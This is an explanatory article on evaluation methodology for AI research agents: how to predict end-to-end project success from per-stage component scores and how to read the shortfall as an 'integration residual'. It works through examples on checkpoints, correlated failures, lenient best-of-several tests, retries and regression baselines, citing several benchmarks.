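# Estimating integration ability from the gap between component scores and end-to-end success

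## What does it mean to measure integration ability as a residual?

Companies and academic groups increasingly give research work to AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a command line. Evaluators test these agents on single stages of a project and on whole projects, and the results often disagree. For example, an agent tested on the separate stages of a small empirical study usually succeeds at cleaning raw data, implementing a written method given a clean dataset, running the experiment given working code, and analysing finished results. But when the same agent gets only the research question and has to do all four stages in a row, it seldom produces a correct study.

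Some evaluators use an agent's stage results to predict how often it should finish the whole project, then treat any shortfall from that prediction as a sign of how well the agent integrates its work. Statisticians call the difference between an observed result and its prediction a residual, which gives the method its name. Whether this residual measures an ability is an open question, because many other factors can affect it.

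One real counterpart is *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which coding agents analyzed a fruit-fly experiment. The agents passed several of the seven stages when given each one alone, but never reached a correct final result when they ran the analysis from start to finish. This case is messier than the invented one because every agent also failed one of the stages, tracking the flies' bodies on video, when given it alone.

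### The terms

A component score is an agent's success rate on one stage when evaluators test that stage separately, starting from a prepared checkpoint. The checkpoint fixes the files the agent finds, the history it can see, the information it has and the budget it may use. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divided the project behind a published paper into seven stages, from literature review to paper writing, and ran each stage in a fresh workspace that held the published paper's own outputs for all the earlier stages. Correct intermediate results that the evaluator supplies in place of the agent's own are called gold inputs. End-to-end success is the rate at which an agent completes the whole task in one continuous run, working from its own earlier results. In the end-to-end runs in *ResearchFlow-Eval*, the agent started from a research brief and carried out all seven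 stages in one workspace. It could go back and revise its earlier files, but any mistakes it didn't correct carried forward.

Step scores from inside a whole run differ from component scores, although the two are easy to confuse. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) describes research tasks that typically have eight steps, including obtaining data, implementing a method and its competitors, running controlled experiments, testing the results statistically and writing a report. The agents in the benchmark's original results completed as much as 70% of the steps on average, yet none completed every step in more than 3% of the tasks. Errors in early steps can lower the scores of later ones. If a required model fails to load, the metrics, statistical comparisons and follow-up experiments that need it may all score zero. The 70% average therefore includes the effects of earlier failures,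 which a component score is meant to exclude.

Expected success is the end-to-end success rate that a stated rule predicts from the component scores. The simplest rule multiplies the success rates of all required stages, and another fits a regression over many models. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that must make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time when tested separately. Multiplication predicts that it will complete all four about 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, its end-to-end success rate is 70 percentage points below its 80% rate on each repair. The need to succeed four times in a row accounts for 39 of those points, and the remaining 31 are the integration residual.

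Evaluators can state the residual as a difference, expected minus observed success, or as a log-ratio, the natural logarithm of expected success divided by observed success. In the example, the difference is 31 points and the log-ratio is about 1.41, a factor of roughly four. The choice matters when comparing agents, because a drop from 95% to 64% is also 31 points but only a factor of about 1.5. In either form, a positive residual means the agent did worse than predicted, zero means it did as predicted, and a negative residual means it did better, which can happen when an agent notices and repairs an early mistake in the full run. Some authors subtract expected from observed success, so their figures need a sign change before they can be compared with the others.

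The subtraction also needs two numbers on the same scale. Success rates meet this requirement, but scores out of 100 from a grading rubric may not, because they depend on how the graders weighted the parts. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, give the experimental stage half of the total. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises a related concern that benchmark scores in general may support only a ranking, which would show that one model is better than another but not by how much. The size of a residual calculated from such scores would mean little.

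Component scores and end-to-end results must come from the same agent configuration, meaning the same model and the same scaffold (the prompts, tools, memory and control loop around the model). The scaffold can determine whether a model succeeds at a task. In the fruit-fly study, GPT-5.4 generally succeeded at locating points on the flies' bodies when it ran in OpenAI's Codex, but failed all three attempts in another scaffold, Terminus-2. If the stage tests were run in one scaffold and the whole projects in the other, the difference between scaffolds could produce a residual unrelated to integration.

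A latent factor is an unobserved variable that researchers infer from how scores on several tests vary together across models. Nearly all AI benchmarks load on one such factor, usually called general capability, so a model that scores high on one benchmark tends to score high on the others. Integration ability, the supposed ability to combine stages into a working whole, would have to be something beyond general capability.

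### Why evaluators compare the two

Whole projects can be tested directly, but building and grading them takes a lot of work. In the fruit-fly pipeline, a single stage can take a developer days or months to build by hand. Horstmann and colleagues had to work with domain scientists to set tolerances for correct answers, and when they checked the scientists' own reference solutions, they found bugs that peer review had missed. Jiang and colleagues wrote 99 rubric items to grade one project derived from one paper. Grading is laborious partly because a report may describe an experiment that the code never ran. Each whole-project task in *AstaBench* (2025), a suite of scientific research tests, therefore has a list of required elements, and the grader compares several kinds of evidence for each element. A human check of 50 such gradings found 92% of them correct.

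Stage tests are shorter and show more precisely where an agent fails. If the first three stages of a project each succeed half the time, only one full run in eight reaches the fourth stage with the earlier work done correctly, so an evaluator needs about eight runs to observe that stage once. A checkpoint starts the agent there every time. But someone has to divide the project, build each starting state and make sure that the pieces fit together. Peng and colleagues say that one thing that would undermine their proposal is if compatible checkpoints proved too expensive to build for representative coding benchmarks.

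Another reason to measure the residual is forecasting. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The report describes AI research as a process of many steps in which a failure at any one can hold up the whole, and it states that capabilities advance "when all the steps go right together". Most of the available evidence is about the steps, so anyone using it to judge the 2028 goal needs to know whether success on steps predicts success on projects. The residual is meant to measure the error in that prediction.

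### What OpenAI's task figures measure

The most prominent recent figures on the steps come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". "Jagged" is the field's word for an uneven profile of skills. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that reach expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without anyone stepping in, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success was uneven across types of work. Between August 1 and October 18, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code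 that serves models.

The success rates are impressive and have risen steeply since March, but some of the rise may come from the researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that people may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better delegation and better agents would both raise the rate.

None of the figures measures how often an agent would complete a whole project. Suppose a project consisted of five tasks of two to four hours each. If failures were independent, agents that succeed at 46% of such tasks would complete about 2% of these projects. If an agent always got either all or none of a project's tasks right, they would complete 46%. The published rates are compatible with both. They also pool tasks from many projects, and agents are less likely to complete a project that needs a lot of serving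 code than one that mostly needs monitoring.

A delegated task also differs from a stage in a continuous run because the researcher has judged the work ready to hand over and can check the result before starting the next task. Any mistakes the researcher catches don't reach later tasks. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The November figures exclude such tasks from the success count, but they cannot show what would have happened if the agent had continued from its own unchecked output.

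Anthropic's comparable statistic does not settle the matter either. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision.

A benchmark can come closer to a true component score by restoring a fixed starting state. *ARE-bench* (2026) does this with real research workspaces. The agent is given the code, papers, configurations and logs of an ongoing project, a summary of earlier requests that still apply, and one new request. The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, met every requirement in about 66% of runs. Part of the task resembles integration, since the agent must respect decisions made earlier in the project. However, the agent does not have to deal with the consequences of its own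 earlier work, which is the condition under which a shortfall could appear.

### Three readings of a shortfall

If evaluators have done all this carefully and find a positive residual, one interpretation is that combining stages is a separate ability in which the agent is weak. Horstmann and colleagues lean toward this interpretation when they attribute their agents' failures to lapses in sustained attention. In long runs, the agents broke file-format rules that they had followed on single stages. If this interpretation is right, models with equal component scores could differ in end-to-end success, and the difference should recur across projects. Forecasts based on component scores would be too high for as long as integration lagged behind, and developers would have a specific weakness to work on.

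A simpler explanation for the shortfall is general capability. A stronger model presumably keeps track of more, checks its work better and recovers from more of its mistakes, and a long project gives it many more occasions to do so than a short test. Its advantage would therefore be clearer in whole projects than in stage tests that most models pass. The shortfall would still be real, but it would shrink as models improved across the board. A forecaster wouldn't need to measure it, because it would add no information about a model beyond its average score on ordinary benchmarks.

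The gap may also arise because the prediction was too high, not because the agent lacks an ability. A checkpoint can reveal how to divide the problem, or the separate stages can receive more total time and retries than the full run. Multiplying the component scores may assume an independence that does not hold. With few runs, chance alone can produce a gap. Some alarming contrasts are not residuals at all, because nobody calculated an expected success rate. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work across several business applications, argues that near-zero completion is a "mathematical inevitability" when a task has 10 to 20 points to verify and agents pass each of them well under 95% of the time. At exactly 95%, independent checks would still let between 36% and 60% of tasks through, so the argument depends on how far below 95% the agents are. In the eight-step research tasks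 mentioned earlier, eight independent steps at 70% each would all succeed about 6% of the time, so a completion rate of 3% is not very surprising.

A single residual can contain some of each of these, so Peng and colleagues do not treat it as a causal answer. In their example of the four repairs, a fourfold gap between expected and observed success could arise because earlier edits damaged the code, a long transcript distracted the model, or the agent lost track of the goal, and the residual would be the same in each case.

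## How is end-to-end success predicted from component scores?

Peng and colleagues give the most detailed procedure in a July 2026 position paper, which recommends how to evaluate long tasks and illustrates the advice with invented numbers, but reports no new experiment. The central idea is older. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues wanted to estimate how likely agents were to complete dangerous tasks when full runs succeeded too rarely to measure this directly. They split each task into milestones and started the agent from a prepared state at each one. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) explains that this "milestone method" essentially multiplies the milestone success rates. Peng and colleagues want evaluators to do the full runs as well and study the difference between the predicted and actual success rates.

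### The procedure

The evaluator first divides the project into stages and writes down what counts as passing each one. Peng and colleagues want every stage to end at a checkable result, not after a set number of turns or tool calls. For the small empirical study described earlier, the evaluator might require the cleaned dataset to contain the right participants, the code to give the correct output on a test case, the experiment to cover all its conditions, and the analysis to reach the correct estimate.

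Next, the evaluator builds a checkpoint for each stage, starts the agent there many times and counts the passes. The pass rate estimates qᵢ, the probability that the agent passes stage i from that checkpoint when all earlier stages are complete. A different checkpoint can give a different qᵢ. For example, an agent may do better at the analysis stage with an empty context than with a long transcript of earlier work, so the evaluator has to state which starting context the prediction is for.

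The checkpoints also have to fit together. For example, an agent might clean the data correctly but store one row per participant, while the next checkpoint contains a dataset with one row per measurement. Both formats are valid, but no single run would go through both, so the two component scores belong to different versions of the project. Peng and colleagues give the product of success rates from such separately chosen clean states its own name, the oracle-scaffolded baseline, because it needs additional assumptions.

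If every stage is necessary and the checkpoints lie on one path, expected success is the product of the stage rates:

expected success = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Say the agent passes cleaning 90% of the time, implementation 80%, running the experiment 85% and analysis 90%. The prediction is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9, or about 0.55. Peng and colleagues ask evaluators to calculate it before the full runs, which prevents them from picking a convenient rule afterwards. The evaluator then gives the same agent configuration the research question alone and lets it do the whole study, again many times. If it succeeds in 35% of these runs, the shortfall is 20 percentage points. In log units, it is

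log residual = ln(expected ÷ observed) = ln(0.55 ÷ 0.35) ≈ 0.45

which means that the prediction was about 1.6 times too high. Peng and colleagues call this quantity the horizon residual.

A benchmark with many projects needs a separate prediction for each project. For example, if an easy project has two stages with 90% success rates and a hard project has two stages with 30% success rates, the products are 81% and 9%, which average 45%. Averaging each stage's rate across the projects first gives 60% for both stages and a prediction of only 36%. An agent that achieved the 45% implied by its component scores would then appear to beat the prediction by nine percentage points.

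Evaluators could also reasonably divide the same project in different ways. If they tested running and analysing the experiment as one stage, any trouble the agent has with analysing its own results would lower the component score. If the agent passed this combined stage 70% of the time, instead of the 77% that the separate rates imply, expected success would fall to 50% and the shortfall to 15 points. If the whole project counted as a single stage, there would be no residual. Peng and colleagues therefore want evaluators to repeat the calculation under several reasonable divisions and checkpoint rules, and to call a result robust only if its sign stays the same. They accept that their proposal would be much weaker if the sign often changed.

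### Where a mismatch surfaces

The log residual splits into one term per stage. Let rᵢ be the rate at which the agent passes stage i in the full runs, counting only the runs that have passed every earlier stage. Observed success is r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ, so

log residual = ln(q₁/r₁) + ln(q₂/r₂) + … + ln(qₙ/rₙ)

Suppose that out of 100 full runs of the study, 90 pass cleaning, 68 go on to pass implementation, 44 pass the experiment and 35 pass the analysis. Cleaning goes as well as predicted, so its term is zero. The terms for implementation, the experiment and the analysis are 0.06, 0.27 and 0.12, which add up to 0.45, so more than half of the shortfall appears when the agent runs the experiment.

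The cause may still lie in an earlier stage. While cleaning the data, the agent may have labelled the experimental conditions inconsistently in a way the acceptance test for cleaning didn't cover. The run passes that stage and the next, then crashes during the experiment because an expected label is missing. The same agent runs the experiment without trouble when it starts from the checkpoint, which has the evaluator's correct labels. The evaluator can therefore use a large term to decide where to start looking, but has to change one thing at a time to find the cause, for example by swapping in a correct dataset just before the experiment and checking whether the term shrinks.

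The later terms also rest on less data. In this example, 100 runs test the cleaning stage, but only the 44 in which every earlier stage succeeded test the analysis.

### When the product is the right prediction

Each qᵢ is conditional on earlier success, so multiplying them gives the exact end-to-end success rate even if the stages of a project are not independent. The calculation does require qᵢ to equal rᵢ, meaning that the agent succeeds as often from the evaluator's checkpoints as from the states it reaches by itself. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) explains in a mathematical appendix that a success rate averaged over standalone inputs may not hold for the states that earlier stages produce. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, call a similar premise the transport assumption and note that tests from prepared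 states cannot check it.

The difference between qᵢ and rᵢ can also make end-to-end success higher than the product of the component scores. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the example of a hidden factor, set before the run starts, that makes every attempt in the run succeed or every attempt fail. If the factor is favourable half the time, two stages tested separately each have a success rate of 50%. The product is 25%, but the agent completes both stages in 50% of full runs.

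Højmark and colleagues checked the milestone method on ten multi-step tasks, with 100 full runs per task and 100 samples per milestone. When they counted a full run as successful only if the agent had submitted the correct answer to every milestone in the right order, the product of the milestone success rates agreed with the observed rate, within its margin of error, on nine of the ten tasks. However, they had started the agent at each milestone from its own earlier successful runs, so the separate tests and the full runs began from similar states. The agreement is therefore weak evidence of what would happen with gold inputs.

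The product of the stage rates predicted success less accurately when Højmark and colleagues counted only the final answer. It was consistently too low, and on seven tasks the true rate lay outside the margin of error. They had chosen tasks in which each step depended on the one before, which should have suited the method. They attribute the underestimates to the fixed list of milestones, which covers only some of the ways to reach a correct answer. An evaluator who multiplies stage rates but grades only the final answer may therefore find a negative residual that isn't caused by good integration.

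### Attempts to apply it

Peng and colleagues compared nine earlier studies of long tasks with their procedure and concluded that none had carried out the full sequence. They also write that every component exists in some published evaluation, but their own table lists no study that tested alternative protocols and only one that even partly combined stage scores into an expected success rate.

On SWE-Milestone, a coding benchmark in the researchers' comparison, agents scored roughly 80% or higher on milestones tested separately, but the best score was 38% when agents kept building on their own code. The researchers didn't multiply the separate scores along each chain of dependent milestones, so it is unclear how much of the drop that product would have predicted.

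*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models repair jobs in simulated business software, first as single subtasks and then in chains of up to 20. The models passed 93% of the single subtasks. Multiplying each model's own subtask pass rates gave an expected success rate of 41.4% on chains of 20, but the models completed 74.4%. The residual, expected minus actual success, is −33 points, or −0.59 in log units.

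These models did not necessarily integrate their work unusually well. Wan and colleagues graded each chain on its final result and the earlier steps it depended on, so an agent could pass without completing all 20 subtasks. Successful runs on the longest chains had a median of only 14 tool calls. They also think success is correlated within a chain, because a model that handles the early part of a simulated environment tends to handle the rest. Either explanation would make the residual negative, and they did not measure how much each contributes.

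*AstaBench* makes a rougher version of the same calculation for research. An agent with a 70% chance of success on each of about ten steps would complete them all about 3% of the time, which is close to the highest rate observed in the benchmark's end-to-end tests, 5%. But the 70% is an average of step scores from inside whole runs, not of component scores. The prediction also depends heavily on the number of steps. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* reports that the harder tasks typically take 10 to 15 steps, and at 70% per step, an agent would complete all 15 only 0.5% of the time.

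### Points or ratios

Even when evaluators agree on the rule, they can disagree about which agent has the larger residual if some measure it in percentage points and others in log units. Suppose a weaker agent passes each of the four stages 60% of the time, so its expected success is 13%. If it has the same log residual as the stronger agent, 0.45, it completes about 8% of the projects, which is about 5 points below expectation. The stronger agent falls short by 20 points, four times as much. The weaker agent could never fall short by 20 points, because its expected success is only 13%.

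Expressing the residual in percentage points suits a forecaster who wants to know how many finished studies to expect. The log-ratio suits comparisons between agents better if poor integration removes a fixed share of the surviving runs at each stage. The log residual then grows with the length of the project. For example, a residual of 0.45 over four stages is about 0.11 per stage, and the same loss per stage would give 0.91 over eight stages. The log-ratio also becomes unstable when either success rate is close to zero.

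Whether the gap between models grows or shrinks with task length can depend on the scale used. In Wan and colleagues' results, the gap between the best and worst models grew from 20 percentage points on single subtasks to 29 on the longest chains, which suggests that long tasks separate models better. On a log-odds scale, which uses the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, the gap shrank from 2.1 to 1.2.

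### Weakest stages and averages

An evaluator can also combine the same component scores by a different rule. For the agent that completes 35% of its full runs, the results are:

| Rule | Expected success | Shortfall in points | Log residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 55% | 20 | 0.45 |
| Weakest stage | 80% | 45 | 0.83 |
| Plain average | 86% | 51 | 0.90 |

The weakest-stage rule uses the lowest component score as the prediction. It is correct if every run that passes implementation, the hardest stage, also passes the other three. If all stages are necessary and the stage rates carry over to the full run, the lowest score is also an upper limit on end-to-end success, because an agent cannot finish the project more often than it passes the hardest stage. The plain average exceeds this limit.

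The component scores also set a lower limit on end-to-end success. If no two stages ever failed in the same run, the failure rates of 10%, 20%, 15% and 10% would add up to 55%, leaving 45% of runs successful. The observed success rate is only 35%. Sampling error aside, correlation between the stages cannot explain all of the shortfall, so at least one stage must have performed worse in the full runs than in its separate test.

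Averages are compensatory rules, meaning that strength in one area offsets weakness in another. They are appropriate when graders add up points for each stage, because a good analysis then makes up for poor data cleaning. They are hard to justify when a single failed stage makes the final result wrong.

Measurement layouts make the choice between such rules explicit. They are statistical models that predict whether an agent will succeed at a task from the agent's capabilities and the task's demands. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris et al., 2023) introduced the method. The layouts multiply capabilities when one is useless without another, add them when one can replace another, and can use a generalised mean for cases in between. For agents that had to find a reward in a simulated arena, the layout multiplied the scores for navigation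 and vision, because an agent that cannot see gains nothing from moving well.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, turn the choice into a single adjustable number, τ. For each capability that a test item requires, they calculate a margin m, the amount by which the agent's level exceeds the demand. They then combine the margins:

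combined margin = −(1/τ) × ln(average of e^(−τm))

As τ approaches zero, this becomes the plain average of the margins. As τ grows, the smallest margin counts for more, until only the weakest capability matters. Suppose an agent exceeds one demand by 2 and falls short of another by 1. Without the model's constant term, the agent's predicted chance of success is 62% under averaging, 41% at τ = 1 and 27% under the weakest-link rule.

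Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 after a test with 20 simulated agents whose true capabilities they knew. The correlation between true and estimated levels for the worst-estimated capability was 0.61 under averaging, 0.76 at τ = 1 and 0.72 at τ = 2. The simulated agents followed the same rule that the researchers used to analyse them, so the test shows which setting makes capabilities easiest to estimate but not how demands combine in real tasks.

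Prunty and colleagues rate AI systems for types of work using a weighted power mean of the systems' capabilities, with a setting for how far strengths offset weaknesses. When they varied this setting, an average of nearly 12 of the 15 pairwise orderings among six systems stayed the same. A poor choice of rule can therefore leave a ranking largely unchanged, but it makes a residual wrong, because the residual depends on the size of the prediction. Their ratings also aren't success probabilities, so subtracting an observed success rate from them wouldn't give a meaningful residual.

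These rules also describe a different situation from a research project, because they combine demands that one item makes at the same time, while the agent in a project has to succeed several times in a row. A power mean of the four component scores lies between 80% and 90% whatever its exponent, so it cannot give the 55% that comes from multiplying the scores.

### Branches and retries

The product describes a single pass through the project, but real agents return to earlier stages, try again and take different routes. For projects where this happens, Peng and colleagues recommend a checkpoint simulator. The evaluator estimates how often the agent moves from each state to the next, falls back or fails, and then simulates complete projects from those rates.

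The simulation needs to include how much progress a failure erases. For example, if a project has two stages, each with a 50% success rate, an agent that tries each stage once completes the project 25% of the time. Now suppose the agent gets four stage attempts in total. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs two successes in a row and completes the project 50% of the time. If it keeps the stages it has finished, any two successes are enough, and it completes the project 69% of the time.

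Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues derive formulas for when success is rare. With k stages, a small success rate p at each and a budget of B attempts, the chance of completion is about B·pᵏ if each failure erases all progress, and about (B·p)ᵏ/k! if the agent keeps its progress. They aim to show that an agent is unlikely to complete a dangerous task. Suppose it fails all ten tests at each of four stages. If the transport assumption holds, then at 97.5% confidence its risk of completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1% when failures erase all progress. When the agent keeps its progress, the 1% limit holds for only ten attempts.

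Real retries raise success much less than the simulation would predict if it treated each retry as independent. In the four-stage study, one independent retry per stage would raise expected success from 55% to 92%, and the shortfall from 20 points to 57. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) cites results for the coding agent Verdent, which solved 76.1% of software issues at the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. Independent retries would have given 98.6%. The paper attributes the difference to failed attempts, which stay in the agent's context and damage later ones. Uneven difficulty could produce a similar pattern, because the issues left after the first attempt tend to be the hard ones. The paper gives that reason for another agent, which solved 33.2% of issues in one attempt and 49.5% in five fresh attempts, against a prediction of 86.7%.

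*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a method that uses records of agents at work to estimate, rather than guess, how likely an agent is to move from one state to another. It groups the agent's steps into states, such as planning or reading a tool's output, and counts how often each state leads to another state, to success or to failure. The resulting model, an absorbing Markov chain, gives the probability of success within any number of steps, including loops and retries. The model assumes that the next move depends only on the current state, not on how the agent got there, and the method includes tests of this assumption. In seven controlled sets of records, its success curves stayed within about five points of data it had not used. Tests on records from real coding benchmarks are still to come.

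To measure integration, the evaluator has to estimate the chain's transition probabilities from checkpoint tests rather than from full runs. A chain fitted to full runs already includes any trouble the agent has with its own earlier work, so its prediction should come close to the observed success rate and leave little residual.

### Regression across models

A regression baseline replaces assumptions about how stages combine with a pattern found in data. The evaluator collects component scores and end-to-end scores for many models and fits an equation such as

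end-to-end score = a + b₁ × cleaning + b₂ × implementation + b₃ × running + b₄ × analysis

The residual is the predicted score minus the actual score, so it is positive when a model scores lower on whole projects than the equation predicts. Statistical software usually subtracts in the opposite order and would report this residual as negative.

This approach can use rubric scores as well as success rates, because the coefficients convert between scales. It also estimates from the data how much each stage matters. But the equation above is compensatory, meaning that a high score on one stage makes up for a low score on another. An evaluator who believes every stage is necessary can fit the logarithms of the scores instead, which gives a weighted product. Either version needs results from many more models than it has coefficients, and those models must be similar enough for one equation to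 describe them all.

A regression cannot show that agents in general integrate their work badly, because in an ordinary regression with a constant term, the residuals average zero across the models. Suppose every model completes exactly half as many projects as the product of its component scores predicts. Each model then has a log residual of 0.69 under the product baseline, but a regression on the logarithms would absorb the halving into its constant term and leave every residual at zero.

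The result for one model therefore depends on which others the evaluator includes. Burden and colleagues point out that when psychometric methods estimate ability relative to a population, adding new systems can change the estimates for old ones, and that the population of AI systems is constantly changing. A regression residual has the same weakness. If next year's models complete more projects at the same component scores, the fitted line moves up and an older model shows a larger shortfall, although its results and its residual under the product baseline stay the same.

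## When does a gap appear although integration is not at fault?

An agent that combines its stages perfectly can still show a residual, because the prediction may be wrong. Random sampling error and grading mistakes can push the residual either way. Other distortions are systematic and come from how evaluators test the stages and combine the scores, so repeating the same procedure makes the estimate more precise but no more accurate. Some of these distortions create a false shortfall, and others hide a real one by lowering the prediction.

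### Mixed difficulty

An evaluator who averages stage rates across easy and hard projects before multiplying them gets too low a prediction, which can hide a real shortfall. Suppose an agent passes each of four stages 95% of the time in half of the projects and 45% of the time in the other half. Each stage averages 70%, so the pooled prediction is 24%, but multiplying within each project and then averaging gives 43%. If the agent actually completes 30% of the projects, it beats the pooled prediction by 6 points even though it is 13 points short of the correct one.

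Averaging stage scores across projects makes the prediction too high when different projects are hard at different stages. Suppose that in half the projects an agent has a 95% success rate at each of the first two stages and 45% at each of the last two, and that the order is reversed in the other half. Without any integration problem, the agent should complete 18% of each kind. But every stage averages 70% across all projects, which gives a pooled prediction of 24%, so the agent seems to fall 6 points short.

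The effect can be large when there are many stages. In the tests of simulated business software described earlier, the models passed 92.9% of single subtasks, which would give a 23% success rate for chains of 20 (0.929²⁰). Wan and colleagues calculated 41.4% because they multiplied the rates separately for each model and simulated environment, although part of the difference may come from environments they left out of the 41.4%.

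Multiplying within each project before averaging, as Peng and colleagues recommend, removes this distortion. It requires enough runs of every stage of every project, and the average residual can still hide very different individual ones. On chains of two subtasks, Wan and colleagues' predicted and observed rates agreed to within 0.1 points, but only because large residuals in individual environments cancelled out. On chains of 20, the models succeeded 4% and 18% of the time in two environments and about 92% in the other seven. In nearly all the failures in those two environments, the agent did the required work in the software but then returned an answer that the grader rejected. The overall residual of −33 points does not reveal this pattern, which may or may not be a real integration problem.

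### Failures that occur together

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how often two agents fail on the same task. One agent handed its work to the other, and both had to follow the rules of a retail or financial job, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code scored the results, so no language model acted as judge. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran 6,000 tasks in each of three conditions. When both agents used the same model, mistral-small-24b, the results were:

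| Outcome | Observed | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents succeed | 59.7% | 38.1% |
| Only the first succeeds | 0.9% | 22.5% |
| Only the second succeeds | 3.2% | 24.8% |
| Both agents fail | 36.3% | 14.6% |

The first agent succeeded on 60.6% of the tasks and the second on 62.8%. Multiplying these rates predicts that both will succeed on 38.1% of the tasks, but both succeeded on 59.7%. The residual is −22 points, or −0.45 in log units. A real integration problem that cut joint success from 60% to 45% would still leave the residual at −7 points.

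For two stages, Bhardwaj and colleagues show that the error in the product equals the covariance of the two outcomes. The product is therefore too low when success at one stage tends to accompany success at the other. The same tendency makes a prediction based on independence too high when a project needs only one of two agents to succeed, for example because the second agent checks the first. If a mistake gets through only when both fail, independence predicts 85% success, but joint failures as frequent as those in the table would allow only 64%. An evaluator could mistake this gap for poor integration when the cause is that both agents tend to fail on the same problems.

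The first agent's mistakes may have caused some of the joint failures by spoiling the second agent's input, but they can't explain all of them. When agents using the same model worked in parallel and never saw each other's output, both failed in more than 80% of the cases where at least one did. In the handoff, the figure was 90%. Giving the second agent a different model, gemma-3-12b-it, lowered it to 79%, but the product of the component scores still underestimated joint success by 19 points.

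A single research agent normally uses one model for every stage, so its failures may also be correlated across stages. It is unclear how strongly, because the two agents in this experiment worked on the same short task, while cleaning data and analysing results require different skills. An agent could be weak at one but not the other.

The remedy is to use the second agent's success rate on runs where the first agent succeeded. In the table that rate is 98.6%, and 60.6% × 98.6% gives the observed 59.7%. This is why Peng and colleagues define each stage rate as conditional on earlier success. But here the conditional rate comes from the joint runs themselves, so the product has to match the observed rate. To detect an integration problem, the evaluator has to estimate the conditional rate from checkpoints instead. Checkpoint tests, however, include tasks on which the agent would never have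 reached the second stage. Multiplying the stage rates within each task solves this if the only cause is that some tasks are harder than others. It doesn't help with causes that vary between runs of the same task. For instance, an agent that has passed the first stage has probably understood the instructions, while a fresh agent at the second checkpoint may still misread them.

### Lenient component tests

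Some evaluations count a component as passed if at least one of several attempts succeeds. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of success at each of three components and gets eight attempts at each test. It passes each component's test 94% of the time and all three tests 84% of the time. Even if it combines the components perfectly, a single attempt at the whole task succeeds only 2.7% of the time, and at least one of eight attempts succeeds only 20% of the time, which leaves a 64-point gap that integration did not cause.

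The separate tests are easier because one attempt may solve the first component and another the second, without any attempt solving both. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* proves that, for two independent components and two or more attempts, the product of the separate pass rates is always higher than the chance that some attempt solves both. If each component has a 50% chance of success per attempt, two attempts give a product of 56% and a joint chance of 44%. When the success rates are very low, the joint chance is only about 1/K of the product, where K is the number of attempts, so allowing more attempts makes the mismatch worse.

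Evaluators can avoid this by using single-attempt rates for both the components and the whole. They can't reliably convert best-of-several scores to single-attempt rates afterwards, because repeated attempts don't behave like independent draws, as the coding agents' retries showed. In the same paper's arithmetic experiments, a small DeepSeek model solved 8% of a set of three-digit additions in base 7 at the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts, compared with the 93% expected if attempts were independent. A larger DeepSeek model solved 14% of a set of six-digit multiplications at the first attempt but only 84% within 32, compared with an expected 99%.

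Best-of-several scores also hide differences between agents. Wan and colleagues tested 19 models, giving each five attempts at every task. Each model solved between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once, but the share it solved all five times ranged from 42% to 86% across models.

A test that allows only one attempt can still be lenient if it accepts flawed work. Suppose an agent passes each of four stages 90% of the time, so its expected end-to-end success is 66%. But 10% of the results it passes to the next stage contain a mistake that the test misses, and each such mistake ruins that next stage. The agent will then complete 0.9⁴ × 0.9³, or 48%, of the projects. The 18-point gap comes from a weakness in the stages themselves that isn't reflected in the component scores.

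Letting the agent retry until the test accepts its work doesn't solve the problem. If a share w of all attempts is wrong but accepted, and the test rejects a share ρ, then

error rate among accepted results = w ÷ (1 − ρ)

regardless of the number of retries. The paper on intermediate results also derives how low this error rate has to be. To guarantee that a chain of N steps fails no more than a share δ of the time, when later steps may be unable to repair earlier errors, it has to be below 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N). For four stages and a 90% success rate, the limit is 2.6%. Stricter acceptance tests help, but it is hard to write one in advance that covers every property a later stage might need.

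### Clean starts and inherited work

Even if every accepted result is correct, the agent may do better or worse when continuing from its own results than from the evaluator's, which would break the product baseline's main assumption. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* analyzes an agent that retries a step until a check accepts the result, then continues from there. To get a guarantee for the whole chain by multiplying the steps' success rates, the analysis requires a minimum rate for each step that holds from every correct state the agent might reach, not just on average.

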